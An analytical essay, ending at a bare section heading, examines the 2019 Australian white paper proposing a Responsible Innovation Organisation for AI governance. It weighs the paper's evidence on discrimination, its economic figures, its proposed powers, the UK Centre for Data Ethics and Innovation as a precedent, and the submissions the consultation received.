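# The 2019 white paper "Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership" and its proposal for an Australian Responsible Innovation Organisation

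## Why the white paper asked whether Australia needed a new AI body

In January 2019 the Australian Human Rights Commission and the World Economic Forum published the white paper *Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership* for consultation. In it, Nicholas Davis, Sophie Farthing, Edward Santow and Lisa Webber Corr (2019) asked whether Australia needed one organisation to take a central role in promoting responsible innovation in artificial intelligence (AI). They gave it the working name Responsible Innovation Organisation and left open whether it should be a new institution or an existing one with a new role. The white paper was not a statement of government policy. It invited written submissions by 8 March 2019 and said that strong support might lead to a blueprint for the organisation.

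The Commission is Australia's national human rights institution, created by an Act of Parliament in 1986. It works independently of the government, inquiring into human rights problems and recommending remedies. The Forum, whose annual meeting in Davos brings together political and business leaders, describes itself as the international organisation for public-private cooperation. Santow was the Human Rights Commissioner and led the Commission's Human Rights and Technology Project, which the Forum already supported as a partner. Davis was the Forum's head of society and innovation. In a notice on a Commonwealth network's website, CFNHRI's *Commission partners with World Economic Forum on AI governance* (2019), Santow said the joint consultation would bring domestic and international experts together on the problem. The Forum was also supporting an international network on AI governance, and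 the authors thought an Australian body might fit into it.

### The question in the Issues Paper

The idea first appeared in question 7(a) of the Issues Paper that the Australian Human Rights Commission published to launch the Project in July 2018. The Commission asked what Australia should do, besides legislating, to protect human rights when AI informs decisions. It offered three possibilities: an organisation with a central role in promoting responsible innovation; self-regulation or co-regulation, where industry writes some or all of its own rules; and "regulation by design", where engineers build in safeguards from the start. Only the first became the subject of the white paper.

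The Issues Paper announced the white paper for early 2019, so the Commission had decided to write it before anyone had answered the question of whether Australia needed a new AI body. In the white paper, Davis and colleagues called the need for new governance a hypothesis: Australia should match its rising innovation in AI with innovation in how it governs AI. They based this on an early analysis of the responses to the Issues Paper. By late February, Santow was saying in the CFNHRI notice that the early analysis suggested Australia needed a better system of governance. Davis went further while the consultation was still open, writing in an article reposted by Pakistan & Gulf Economist that an Australian organisation should take a central role in AI laws, guidelines and accountability. "Hypothesis" is therefore a fair description of what Davis and colleagues could prove, although they already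 had a view on the answer.

The hypothesis also leaves open whether Australia needs a new body. A country can agree that it needs better governance of AI and still prefer to change its laws or give its current regulators more money. The white paper acknowledged that there were several options but concentrated on one. It argued, roughly, that AI can harm people's rights and existing regulation leaves gaps, that unaddressed harm erodes trust and slows the adoption of AI, and that a lead organisation would help with all of this.

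### Discrimination and decisions nobody can inspect

Davis and colleagues list several ways an AI system can treat people unfairly. Designers carry their own biases into it. The training data may leave some groups out or reflect old prejudice. A lender may include a variable such as private school attendance, or a firm may use a model from one culture in another. Users may also trust the output more than they would trust a person's judgment. Davis and colleagues expected such systems to spread through essential services such as health care and finance, where discriminatory decisions do the most damage to people who are already vulnerable.

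The best-documented case available was COMPAS, an American program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. Some judges used the scores in bail and sentencing decisions. As the Issues Paper recounts, the news organisation ProPublica examined about 5,000 defendants in one Florida county. Of the defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the share with a medium or high risk score was more than twice as large among African Americans as among white people. The program did not use race as an input. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, maintained that the scores were fair but would not disclose how the program worked. One defendant argued that this secrecy denied him due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the use of his score because the sentencing judge had also relied on other factors, but it warned judges about the scores' limits.

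The Australian evidence was thinner. *Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership* referred to "allegations" about policing and cited work on the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, a New South Wales Police scheme aimed at people officers think are likely to offend. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a Sydney legal centre, had raised the same scheme in the first consultation as an example of the possible risks of AI-informed decisions, in its *Submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Consultation* (2018). Neither source has a count comparable to ProPublica's.

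The second half of the premise, opacity, could explain the shortage of proven Australian cases. The Australian Human Rights Commission pointed out that if nobody can see how an algorithm reached a decision, a person who suspects discrimination may be unable to prove it, and discrimination against many people may go unnoticed. If that is right, the shortage is weak evidence either way about whether Australians were safe, and nobody in 2019 knew the scale of the problem.

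The Issues Paper draws an analogy with a judge who sentences young people more harshly than adults for the same conduct. Correcting each sentence on appeal is better than nothing, but removing the judge would be better, and never appointing one like that would be better still. By the same reasoning, someone should inspect an AI system before it makes decisions about people, because compensation afterwards rarely puts them back where they were. This seems to me the strongest part of the case for a new body, though it supports only inspection in advance and leaves open who should inspect. The white paper asked in question 1 what the main goals of government regulation of AI should be, which let respondents say whether these harms mattered most.

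### Gaps between regulators

Davis and colleagues based the second premise mainly on what people had told the Commission in 2018. The Consumer Policy Research Centre and others had argued for a whole-of-government response because gaps were emerging between the responsibilities of portfolios and between statutes. A group of academics had written about self-regulation and co-regulation alongside enforceable sanctions. The white paper did not describe an actual case that had fallen between two regulators, but its question 2 asked which existing bodies play an important role and where the gaps are.

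The white paper also reported that submissions had "consistently expressed support" for a new type of regulatory body. It named only one supporter, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), which recommended a Technology Assessment Office in its *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018). UTS argued that companies under competitive pressure have too little incentive to study harms beyond their own product, and that small companies lack the staff. It also argued that technologies interact across fields, so an assessor confined to medicine or transport would miss some effects, and that an independent office could ask awkward questions that a body exposed to political or commercial fallout might avoid.

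The proposed office would assess particular technologies, companies and uses, certify and periodically recertify them, scan for coming developments, educate the public and coordinate with existing regulators. UTS wanted it to advise the government, which would decide which advice to take. The office would also cover far more than AI, with gene editing and smart drugs among the examples in the submission. This makes it a rather loose precedent for the body imagined in the white paper, which would lead on AI and might have powers to compel.

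UTS acknowledged that the United States Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had closed in 1995, and that critics in the Reagan years had said it duplicated other government work. UTS attributed the closure to an American distaste for regulation and noted that European countries had created 17 similar institutions since the 1970s. Still, any new Australian office would have had to answer the same criticism about duplication.

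UTS also had a stake in the Project, as one of its four major partners and, by its own account, the only academic one. Verity Firth, who wrote one of the submission's two forewords, sat on the expert group that reviewed the white paper before publication. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, but they make UTS's submission poor evidence of demand from outside the Project. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Submission in response to the Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), which two civil liberties groups joined, instead stressed human rights education and Australia's lack of human rights legislation. Without that legislation, a new organisation would have little to enforce.

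The other Australian support came from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator. Its *Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2018), published a month before the white paper, set out preliminary findings on Google, Facebook and similar companies. Davis and colleagues presented the ACCC's proposals as consistent with their own, noting that the ACCC wanted a regulatory authority to investigate "discriminatory and anti-competitive conduct" and report on the effects of key algorithms.

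The ACCC's recommendations, reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Inquiry into digital platforms*, apply "discriminatory" to platforms that favour their own business interests over those of advertisers and competitors, not to discrimination by race, sex or disability. The ACCC also set a threshold of A$100 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue for this oversight, with a similar one for the ranking of news, so it would not cover a bank or a welfare agency using an algorithm. Nor did the ACCC specifically ask for a new institution. According to Bloomberg's *Google, Facebook Face Australia Crackdown Over Market Power* (2018), the job could go to "a new or existing watchdog". Many of its other recommendations would have strengthened the Privacy Act and given the existing privacy regulator more money. The main finding the two inquiries share is that outsiders could not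 tell how important algorithms worked.

### Trust and adoption

The third premise was an economic version of a human rights argument. Davis and colleagues argued that if AI causes serious harm and nobody deals with it, the public will lose confidence in the technology and its benefits will stall. As evidence, they cited an annual survey by the communications firm Edelman, which reported that Australians' trust in business, government, the media and civil society had fallen to record lows.

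That measures trust in institutions. It is weak evidence about trust in AI and no evidence about whether distrust makes a company delay buying it. The white paper rightly claimed only that discrimination "may slow adoption". Its most relevant Australian example was robodebt, the government's automated pursuit of supposed welfare debts, and it listed loss of trust and the cost of later repairs among the consequences. Robodebt shows that a badly designed system can be expensive for the agency that runs it, but not whether it deterred other organisations from adopting AI. None of the consultation questions addressed that directly.

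### The economic figures

The fourth premise is that a lead organisation would help. The white paper said the business case for one would probably rest on its ability to speed up adoption. It suggested that the organisation could give companies practical ways to check a system for bias before release, which would avoid some expensive failures. The organisation could also set a common benchmark that would benefit firms with fair systems, and better Australian systems might sell better abroad. Finally, it could offer expertise to small and medium-sized businesses. This last suggestion does not depend on public trust, and it fits UTS's point that small operators lack expertise.

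*Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership* cited an estimate that automation could add A$2.2 trillion to Australia's cumulative gross domestic product (GDP) between 2017 and 2030 to show what was at stake. The estimate comes from *The Automation Advantage* (2017), a report Google commissioned from the consultancy AlphaBeta, which gives the period as 2015 to 2030. AlphaBeta defined automation as any use of machines for tasks that people would otherwise do, and its examples include the combine harvester and the spell checker.

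The total has two parts. The larger, A$1.2 trillion, is the difference between Australians putting all the time that machines save them into other productive work and putting none of it to use. That depends on retraining and employment policy, which a body for responsible AI would have little influence over. The remaining A$1 trillion, the only part that concerns adoption, is what Australia would gain if its firms caught up with the American rate of automation by 2020 and kept pace until 2030, with all the affected workers still employed. Such estimates also vary widely with their assumptions. McKinsey's *Australia's automation opportunity* puts the possible gain over 15 years at anywhere from A$1.1 trillion to A$4 trillion.

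The white paper's other prominent figure is that only 9 per cent of listed Australian companies were making sustained investments in AI, compared with 20 per cent in the United States. The paper took this figure from *Australian Institute for Machine Learning*, a University of Adelaide brochure promoting a new research institute. The brochure's wording closely follows AlphaBeta's but replaces "automation" with "AI".

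Because it had no international benchmark, AlphaBeta calculated the share of listed firms whose capital spending and labour productivity had both grown by at least 5 per cent between 2010 and 2015. The share was 9.1 per cent in Australia and 20.3 per cent in the United States. These figures did not measure AI, since a mining company that bought bigger trucks and dug more ore per worker could be counted without having any AI.

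The white paper also repeats AlphaBeta's claim that 50 per cent fewer firms were investing in automation in Australia than in comparable economies. The Australian figure was actually about a third below AlphaBeta's average for the "leading countries", which was 13.9 per cent. AlphaBeta defined the leading countries as all those in its sample that scored above Australia, so Australia was bound to fall below their average. Sweden, France and Germany were all within two percentage points of Australia.

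The brochure is also the source of the white paper's claim that AI would add 40 per cent to world GDP by 2030. A few pages later, the University of Adelaide puts the contribution at up to US$15.7 trillion, which is closer to a fifth of world output in 2017.

Even better figures on the value of AI and its slow uptake by Australian firms would not have shown that a new body would speed adoption. That claim needed evidence that fear of discrimination claims or uncertainty about the rules was holding firms back, or a comparison of countries with and without such a body. No such comparison was available. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the nearest foreign model the white paper cited, had only just begun work, and the United States led Australia on AlphaBeta's measure some twenty years after closing its technology assessment office. A Responsible Innovation Organisation might have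 raised adoption by giving firms confidence or lowered it by adding to their costs, and the white paper's figures are compatible with either.

The white paper asked respondents three questions about this part of the case. Question 3 was whether the organisation would bring Australia significant economic or social value, and question 4 was when it would add value to the respondent's own organisation. Question 5 was how to measure the business case, which the paper had not settled.

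## What the Responsible Innovation Organisation would have been

The Responsible Innovation Organisation would have been a new or existing body that led on AI for the whole country. Davis and colleagues mostly described what it "could" do. They said that they were sketching components to start a discussion and did not endorse any specific approach, so respondents had a range of options to consider rather than a single design to accept or reject.

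The organisation would be unlike Australia's traditional oversight bodies, and it would have to set standards for how people develop and use AI. It would probably base these standards on international human rights law, including the rights to privacy, a fair trial and non-discrimination. Liberal democracies had already accepted those norms, so the organisation would not need to invent its own ethics.

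The organisation could cover both government and business, particularly where a decision that relies on AI affects someone's human rights. It could also examine who owns large data sets and whether a few companies hold too many of them, which would have overlapped with the ACCC's role. Davis and colleagues wanted its governance to include the people most exposed to new technology, such as children, older people and people with disability.

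### The list of powers

The white paper lists eight possible powers and functions, some coercive and some not. The first is a power of inquiry modelled on that of the ACCC, which can compel companies to hand over information, documents and evidence. This power would have done the most to reduce opacity, because the organisation could have required a company like Northpointe to explain its scores.

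The organisation could also write standards, codes of practice or regulations on data, check whether people comply, and impose fines. Davis and colleagues gave two models for the penalties but did not choose between them. The Australian Privacy Commissioner has to ask a federal court to penalise a serious or repeated breach of privacy, while the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office can fine an organisation itself or start a criminal prosecution.

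A third coercive power was to adjudicate complaints from people harmed by a decision that AI made or helped to make, and to order remedies. The list names no model for this power.

Four other functions would compel nobody:

- advising the government on data law and policy, and on its own purchases of AI
- evaluating data sets, promoting open data standards and collecting data for training and testing models, to reduce bias
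- building a repository of good practice in consulting the people a technology affects
- writing professional codes of ethics for industry, drawing on existing ones such as those of the IEEE, an international engineering body

Advice on purchasing might have had more force than the others, since a company that wants government contracts has to meet the government's conditions.

### Finkel's certificate

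The remaining item was a certification scheme for AI products, which the white paper credited to Alan Finkel, Australia's Chief Scientist and a member of the expert group that reviewed the paper. In *Human Intelligence 2.0*, a speech in Melbourne, Finkel (2017) imagined an ethical AI stamp called the Asimov, after the science fiction writer. Companies and laboratories could use the stamp if they agreed to certain standards of ethical development. Consumers and governments could then choose to buy only from those that carried it, much as shoppers look for the Fairtrade label on coffee.

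The white paper cited a newspaper report of that speech, but Finkel had since revised the proposal. *Overcoming our mistrust of robots in our homes and workplaces* (Finkel, 2018) renamed it the Turing Certificate and added external audits, so that companies would not certify themselves. Certification would still be voluntary, because he thought a compulsory scheme would be cumbersome for AI. The certificate would cover the company as well as the product. He argued that an app, unlike a washing machine, may change radically within weeks, so the customer has to trust whoever updates it.

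Finkel expected extra sales to cover the cost. He had dreaded international manufacturing standards when his own company was making a device for brain surgery, but found that they helped him build a competitive business. His experience is a reasonable ground for optimism about medical devices, but weaker evidence about lenders, whose customers may never learn that an algorithm assessed them.

The certificate was also a poor match for the white paper's main worries, since it would have done little about AI in policing, welfare or health care. Finkel intended it for everyday consumer products, such as digital assistants. In a later speech, *Your answers are only as good as your questions*, Finkel (2020) stressed that the voluntary scheme would suit only low-risk consumer technologies, and reported no more than "tentative steps" towards it.

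### One loan algorithm and four kinds of body

The list combines three kinds of body. A regulator makes binding rules and penalises breaches, a complaints body decides individual cases, and an advisory centre publishes guidance and advises the government. The white paper's business case adds a fourth kind, a promoter of adoption. Davis and colleagues suggested there that the organisation could make it easier for Australian firms to design and deploy AI, but they did not separate this role from the other three or those three from each other.

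The white paper's example of a loan algorithm that uses private school attendance as a variable shows how much the difference matters. It comes from a chapter Davis wrote for *How unequal?* (2018), a collection from the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA). Neither text names a lender that had done this, and the story that follows is only an illustration.

Suppose a bank's model gives extra points to applicants who attended a private school, and it refuses a loan to a nurse who went to a public school and has always paid her debts. Private schooling partly reflects parents' wealth, so the model favours people from richer families whether or not anyone at the bank intended it.

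A regulator could, without waiting for a complaint, demand the model's variables and the bank's past decisions, rerun the applications without the school variable and compare the results. But it could penalise the bank only if the bank had broken a rule. Schooling, unlike race and sex, is not a protected characteristic, so the regulator would probably have to show that the variable disadvantaged a protected group, or rely on a code that banned the variable.

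A complaints body could order the bank to reconsider the nurse's application or compensate her. But she would have to complain first, and she may know only that the bank rejected her. Davis writes in his CEDA chapter that such cases are hard to bring because private companies often own the code, some models are difficult to interpret even with access to the code, and the models' complexity and expense discourage users from questioning them. A ruling for the nurse would also do little for other rejected applicants unless the bank stopped using the variable.

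An advisory centre could warn lenders about variables that stand in for family wealth, ideally before the bank built its model, and could recommend a change in the law, but the bank and the government could ignore its advice. A promoter of adoption could give the bank a tool for testing the model before release, which would be most useful to a small lender without its own specialists. The promoter would have no remedy if the bank found the problem and launched the model anyway.

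If one organisation held all four roles, the bank would use its testing tool, pass, receive its certificate and launch the model. When the nurse complained a year later, the organisation could rule in her favour only by admitting that its own test had missed the problem. Other banks with doubts about their models might not ask for advice, because the organisation giving it could also demand their documents and seek a fine. If ministers judged the organisation by how quickly firms adopted AI, stopping a model would count against it.

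These conflicts are partly manageable. Many regulators both publish guidance and enforce the law. The organisation could have kept its advisers apart from its investigators, or sent complaints to an independent tribunal. Promotion is harder to combine with enforcement, because the two give the whole organisation conflicting purposes. In their submission to the consultation, *The Potential Roles of a ‘Responsible Innovation Organisation’ in Australia*, Lindsay, Clarke and Greenleaf (2019) insisted on keeping regulation distinct from economic stimulation. The white paper asked how to secure the organisation's independence but did not discuss conflicts between its roles.

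### The British precedent

The main foreign precedent was the United Kingdom's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government announced in November 2017. Davis and colleagues cited it as an example of other countries trying ideas similar to a "new regulatory and governance body". The Centre resembled only the non-coercive half of their list.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport set out the Centre's terms of reference in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its response to a consultation. The Centre would analyse risks and opportunities (including gaps in regulation), identify best practice, and advise the government. Respondents generally agreed that it should not become a regulator. It began as an advisory committee of the department, staffed by civil servants, and its chair had to agree each year's work with the minister.

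The government described this arrangement as temporary. DCMS said it intended to put the Centre on a statutory footing through an Act of Parliament. Until then, the government promised to answer the Centre's substantive recommendations within six months, and the minister would lay its annual report before Parliament.

The British consultation also raised the problem of conflicting roles. Some businesses complained of too much attention to ethics and too little to innovation. Some charities and academics doubted that the Centre could challenge unethical practice while staying close to industry. The government replied that the two aims support each other. Roger Taylor, the outgoing chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, wrote in its *Two year review* (2021) that he had begun with the firm belief that there was no inherent contradiction between them. The aims may well be compatible,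 since a fair loan model can suit both the bank and the nurse, but that leaves open who should decide when the two parties disagree.

The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was never put on a statutory footing. A ministerial statement of September 2021, UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), gave it the primary role of "operationalising government's data and AI policy". Ministers no longer planned to make it statutory, and it would not report to Parliament separately from its department. Its advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, according to the government's page *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* reported that there was no public announcement.

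In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from the title and adding "adoption". It said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission". A minister later said that the remit had not changed, in an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). That is plausible, because the larger change had come in 2021.

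The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit had about 33 full-time staff in early 2024, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. Its farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), announced in January that the technology department was dividing up the unit's work. The public sector work went to the Government Digital Service, the work on checking commercial AI systems to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the research on public attitudes to a team on digital inclusion.

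In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the department itself with the business and trade department and moved digital policy elsewhere, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported. In August the MP Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee, was still asking ministers to confirm where its teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). The closest thing the Centre has to a successor is a panel with an independent chair and 14 outside members, which first met in March 2026. According to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, the panel advises on and scrutinises the government's own AI, a much narrower field than the Centre's.

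The useful lesson for Australia is that the Centre's independence depended on ministers, who could remove its reporting duty, board, name and finally its separate existence because no Act protected any of these. Even an Act doesn't guarantee independence or survival, since Congress closed the American Office of Technology Assessment, which had one. The Centre's history doesn't show how a regulator or a complaints body would have fared.

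### Question 6 and the plan for reviews

Davis and colleagues put the open design choices to respondents in question 6, which has seven parts. They asked about the organisation's vision and core aims (a), its powers and functions (b), its structure (c), the internal and external expertise it would need (d) and its dealings with bodies that have similar responsibilities (e). Part (f) was about resources, including whether government and industry should fund the organisation jointly and how to secure its independence. Part (g) was about evaluation, monitoring and reporting.

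"Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership" suggested that the organisation could publish at least an annual report through Parliament, and perhaps report more often because the technology moves quickly. The government could have a duty to respond. If the organisation began as a pilot, reviews at 12 and 18 months might show whether it was meeting its objectives.

Those dates would suit an advisory centre, which can publish guidance within a year. They seem early for a regulator that has to write a code, investigate a breach and perhaps go to court. They seem even earlier for detecting any effect on discrimination or AI adoption. The choice of review dates therefore depended on the answers to parts (a) and (b).

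If the proposal received strong support, a "blueprint for action" might follow, which could set out the organisation's core elements and its place among Australia's existing laws and regulators. The white paper did not say how much support would count as strong. A simple tally of supporters would not have helped much, because respondents could have backed the organisation for different reasons, such as hoping for a regulator that could issue fines or hoping for free advice.

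## What the submissions argued about

The white paper was open for comment for about two months, until 8 March 2019. Davis and colleagues also planned to consult experts, and a symposium on the paper took place on 6 March. The Commission received 63 submissions. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) lists 56 of them by name and counts the other seven as confidential.

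The deadline was not strict. Allens Hub's *Hub Submission* (2019), a notice from a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, dates the centre's answers to 13 March. The University of Western Australia's repository dates *Response to the Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum* (2019), by Julia Powles and three co-authors, to April. The last submission on the Commission's list, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2019), the national privacy regulator, is dated 19 June, more than three months after the deadline.

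The named respondents included:

- universities and academics, such as the University of Melbourne, the Allens Hub and the University of Queensland's Centre for Policy Futures
- technology companies and industry bodies, from Microsoft and the Digital Industry Group (whose members include Google and Facebook) to small AI firms such as Remi AI and Northraine
- regulators and other public bodies, including the eSafety Commissioner, the Victorian information commissioner and the National Archives
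- the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) and the Australian Services Union
- civil liberties and consumer groups, such as Electronic Frontiers Australia, Access Now and the Consumer Policy Research Centre
- professional bodies, including the Law Council of Australia and the college for radiologists.

The 56 include no bank, insurer, police force or welfare agency, although Davis and colleagues were worried about the kind of decisions these organisations make. UTS is also missing, even though the white paper had relied on its proposal for a technology assessment office.

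Respondents chose whether to reply, so the submissions don't show what share of Australians, or of Australian companies, wanted a new body. The questions also steered the answers, since four of the six were about the organisation and none asked whether respondents would prefer better-funded regulators or a stronger discrimination law. Counting names would also be misleading, because Roger Clarke made one submission alone and another with two co-authors.

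People with poor internet access were probably the least likely to email a submission. *Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum White Paper on AI*, by the employers' association Ai Group, quotes a 2018 index in which the most digitally excluded Australians included people on low incomes, people over 65, people who had not finished school and people with disability. Davis and colleagues had wanted the organisation to include two of these groups.

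The submissions are better evidence of which objections informed people could think of and how well the proposal stands up to them, though the record is uneven even on these questions. The Final Report's chapter on a new AI body cites 14 of the 56 named submissions, often for a single point. It also presents these submissions as views on an AI Safety Commissioner, which nobody had proposed when they were written.

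### Promoting innovation and protecting rights

Lindsay and colleagues accepted that a government could both regulate AI and stimulate the industry, as long as separate organisations did the two jobs. They called the name Responsible Innovation Organisation "a completely inappropriate title" because it implied a role in developing industry. They expected economic aims to dominate and distort the body's views if it had that role or sat inside a larger economic agency. They also argued that Australia had no policy organisation that was free of such aims and had permanent, high-level expertise in AI.

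According to Farthing and colleagues, the Allens Hub saw a similar tension, as did Powles and her co-authors. The ACTU, a union federation, wanted the body to concentrate on the full range of human rights, including economic and social rights, which cover work, rather than on privacy alone. The Consumer Policy Research Centre and the charity Effective Altruism ANZ wanted it to give special attention to groups at particular risk from AI, such as people with disability.

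Some participants in the symposium thought that the body should promote innovation as well, and some saw nothing unusual in one public body doing both. Others worried that the two roles could conflict. Farthing and colleagues attribute these views to the symposium without naming speakers, so the balance of opinion there is unknown. They also report that Microsoft and the Digital Industry Group warned against stifling innovation or weakening the digital economy. Any AI regulator could heed that warning by showing restraint, without also promoting AI.

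Two small AI firms, Northraine and Braneshop, made a fuller case for combining the aims. Walter, Kemka and colleagues, in *Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum Project Submission*, put innovation first among the goals of regulation, which also included equity, competition and minimising harm. They made much the same argument about trust and adoption as Davis and colleagues, saying that certification would give consumers confidence. They were open about their own interest, as Braneshop teaches AI skills and they expected the organisation to open up "significant education opportunities".

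Walter and colleagues are less convincing on how to measure the business case. They suggested tracking the money AI makes, the number of AI engineers, and the number and success rate of AI start-ups, as well as asking how explainable algorithms are and whether consumers feel safe. Most of the economic measures would rise in a boom even if the organisation had done nothing useful. Lindsay and colleagues thought strictly econometric measures were neither possible nor desirable for a body like this.

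The two camps sometimes meant different things by "innovation". The Centre for Policy Futures' *Submission to Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum's 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2019) treats "responsible innovation" as an established research approach that studies how a society can have a say in the futures that new technology creates. The Centre wanted the organisation to work with research funders on subjects such as AI that can explain its decisions. The Centre had a stake in the term because it led a multi-million dollar research collaboration on responsible innovation with CSIRO, the national science agency.

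Lindsay and colleagues' objection is hard to answer if the organisation has to speed up adoption, which Davis and colleagues had based the business case on. The objection is much weaker if the organisation funds research into explainable AI, which is very different from helping a company sell software.

### Who should enforce the rules

OAIC objected that it already held many of the powers suggested for a new regulator. Under the Privacy Act it could audit organisations, investigate complaints, make codes and guidelines, and examine proposed laws that might affect privacy. It said a second body with similar powers could fragment privacy protection and leave companies and individuals unsure which rules applied or whom to complain to. OAIC preferred a centre of expertise that other regulators could draw on, and suggested the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a model because it was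 not a regulator.

OAIC thought the existing framework, with adjustments, could deal with much more than privacy. The Australian Privacy Principles, the 13 rules at the centre of the Act, require organisations to be open about how they handle personal information and to keep it accurate and relevant. OAIC argued that the openness rules could address secret algorithms, and the data quality rules poor training data and poor predictions. It also wanted Australia to consider rights from Europe's data protection law, including a right to know about automated decisions.

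The overlap OAIC described was real, although a regulator has an interest in keeping its role. OAIC's claim about the wider risks is weaker. In the earlier illustration, a bank's loan model favoured applicants from private schools. The information about each applicant's school could be accurate, and if it helped to predict repayment, the bank could also call it relevant. The bank might then comply with the data quality principle and still favour people from richer families.

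The Centre for Policy Futures also opposed a new enforcement agency, but mainly because the strong complaints and investigation roles it saw in the white paper would need a lot of staff and would probably make the agency slow to respond. It proposed something closer to a start-up, modelled on government digital teams such as the United States Digital Service, which have between a few dozen and 100 people. Small groups of specialists would work with an agency or company while it was developing a system, help with human rights problems and tell the government where the law needed changing. The organisation would also test algorithms for bias and issue a certificate similar to the one Finkel had proposed.

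The proposed organisation would not investigate complaints, decide who was liable or issue fines. The Centre would have left privacy to the OAIC, misleading advertising to the ACCC, political advertising to the electoral commissions and health technology to the medicines regulator, and given them more money or wider powers where needed. These examples do not include discrimination, the white paper's main concern.

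Enforcing a rule against discrimination would also have required someone to decide what the rule meant. The Centre imagined a judge who gives Indigenous youths longer sentences than white youths for similar crimes, which looks like bias. If an algorithm shows that Indigenous youths are more likely to reoffend, the same treatment can look scientific, even though the algorithm learned from figures that past bias helped to produce. The Centre suggested that the test for discrimination, and the burden of proving it, might need to differ between government and business, because citizens can expect equal treatment from the state while companies exist to make a profit. This would have been a large change for a body without powers to make, and Davis and colleagues had not raised the idea.

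Other respondents took positions in between. Walter and colleagues wanted the organisation either to enforce rules itself or to report offenders to a body that could. Lindsay and colleagues assumed that AI would need some regulation, including laws against the most harmful uses, but the new body they proposed would mostly have helped Australians contribute to international standards and ethics. According to Farthing and colleagues, the Victorian information commissioner saw a need to build regulators' expertise and improve their coordination. The University of Melbourne suggested a Technology Commissioner within the Human Rights Commission, according to *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* (2019), the university's response to a separate government consultation. The university thought rebuilding the scattered law on technology and human rights from scratch was neither desirable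 nor feasible.

Several respondents, for quite different reasons, wanted more expertise in government without a powerful new AI regulator. The difficulty with this position is getting access to companies' algorithms. The Centre for Policy Futures wanted computer scientists to test even proprietary ones, but a company with something to hide would not volunteer, and the Centre's proposal gave the organisation no power to make it cooperate. The ACCC-style power to demand documents would have solved that problem without making the organisation a court or letting it fine anyone.

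Certification was popular as a gentler alternative to enforcement. Walter and colleagues wanted it to be voluntary, and proposed that a certified image recognition system would have to work equally well on Australians of all colours and appearances. The Centre for Policy Futures recommended several levels of assurance, like those in some cloud computing schemes, instead of a simple pass.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Response to the AHRC and WEF regarding Responsible Innovation in AI* (2019) warned that a certificate the public did not understand could do more harm than no certificate. Its example was ISO 27001, an information security standard. A company can hold the certificate even if assessors examined only some parts of its system, and outsiders can usually see the document listing those parts only after signing a confidentiality agreement. A bank could likewise advertise a certificate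 for its loan model even though the assessment left out the software that decides who sees its loan offers. Extra levels of assurance would not fix this, but publishing what each assessment covered would help.

### Robodebt and the limits of an AI body

The question of whether the organisation should cover only AI had practical consequences, as robodebt shows. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job. They really earned A$2,000 a fortnight and then nothing, but the scheme would assume A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly claimed benefits. It could therefore calculate a debt the person did not owe.

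Robodebt relied on arithmetic, and the Centre for Policy Futures described it as a basic, non-AI algorithm. An organisation whose powers covered only AI in the strict sense would have had no authority over robodebt, although it was one of the white paper's examples.

The Centre gave older examples of the same problem. Child protection services had used statistical tools to score the risk of abuse for more than a decade, and critics had already raised the complaints now made about AI. In the early 1980s, a computer at the Department of Social Security cancelled a person's benefit because it had no record of a returned form. The case went through two tribunals to the Federal Court. The cancellation was wrong, but the person had no remedy because the law allowed appeals only against decisions made by people. Parliament later changed the law.

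The University of Melbourne argued in its response on AI ethics that if special rules apply only to AI, an organisation can avoid them by calling its system something else. It suggested a broader category such as "automated decision-making". The Allens Hub's submission, *Response to 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2019), likewise dealt with systems that have some component of AI or automation.

The Centre for Policy Futures wanted a much broader scope that included genetic technologies and synthetic biology, arguing that the boundaries between these fields and digital technology were blurring. This is hard to reconcile with its plan for a small organisation, because a few dozen specialists could hardly keep up with welfare software, facial recognition and gene editing at once. OAIC could not tell from the white paper whether the organisation would deal with innovations beyond AI. It asked for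 clarity and, if the organisation would do so, for careful attention to existing regulators.

Automated decision-making seems the best of these boundaries. It would include robodebt, the 1980s benefits computer and the bank's loan model, and leave gene editing to others. It would exclude some uses of AI that don't involve decisions about a particular person, such as generating false news stories, but the white paper was mostly about decisions.

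A wider remit would not have been enough to stop robodebt, however. Understanding the averaging error did not take a machine learning expert, but stopping the scheme took authority over Centrelink, which the Centre for Policy Futures had deliberately withheld from its proposed organisation. If Centrelink had invited the organisation's staff in, they could have spotted the error early and advised against the scheme, but Centrelink could still have gone ahead.

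### Paying for the organisation without handing it to industry

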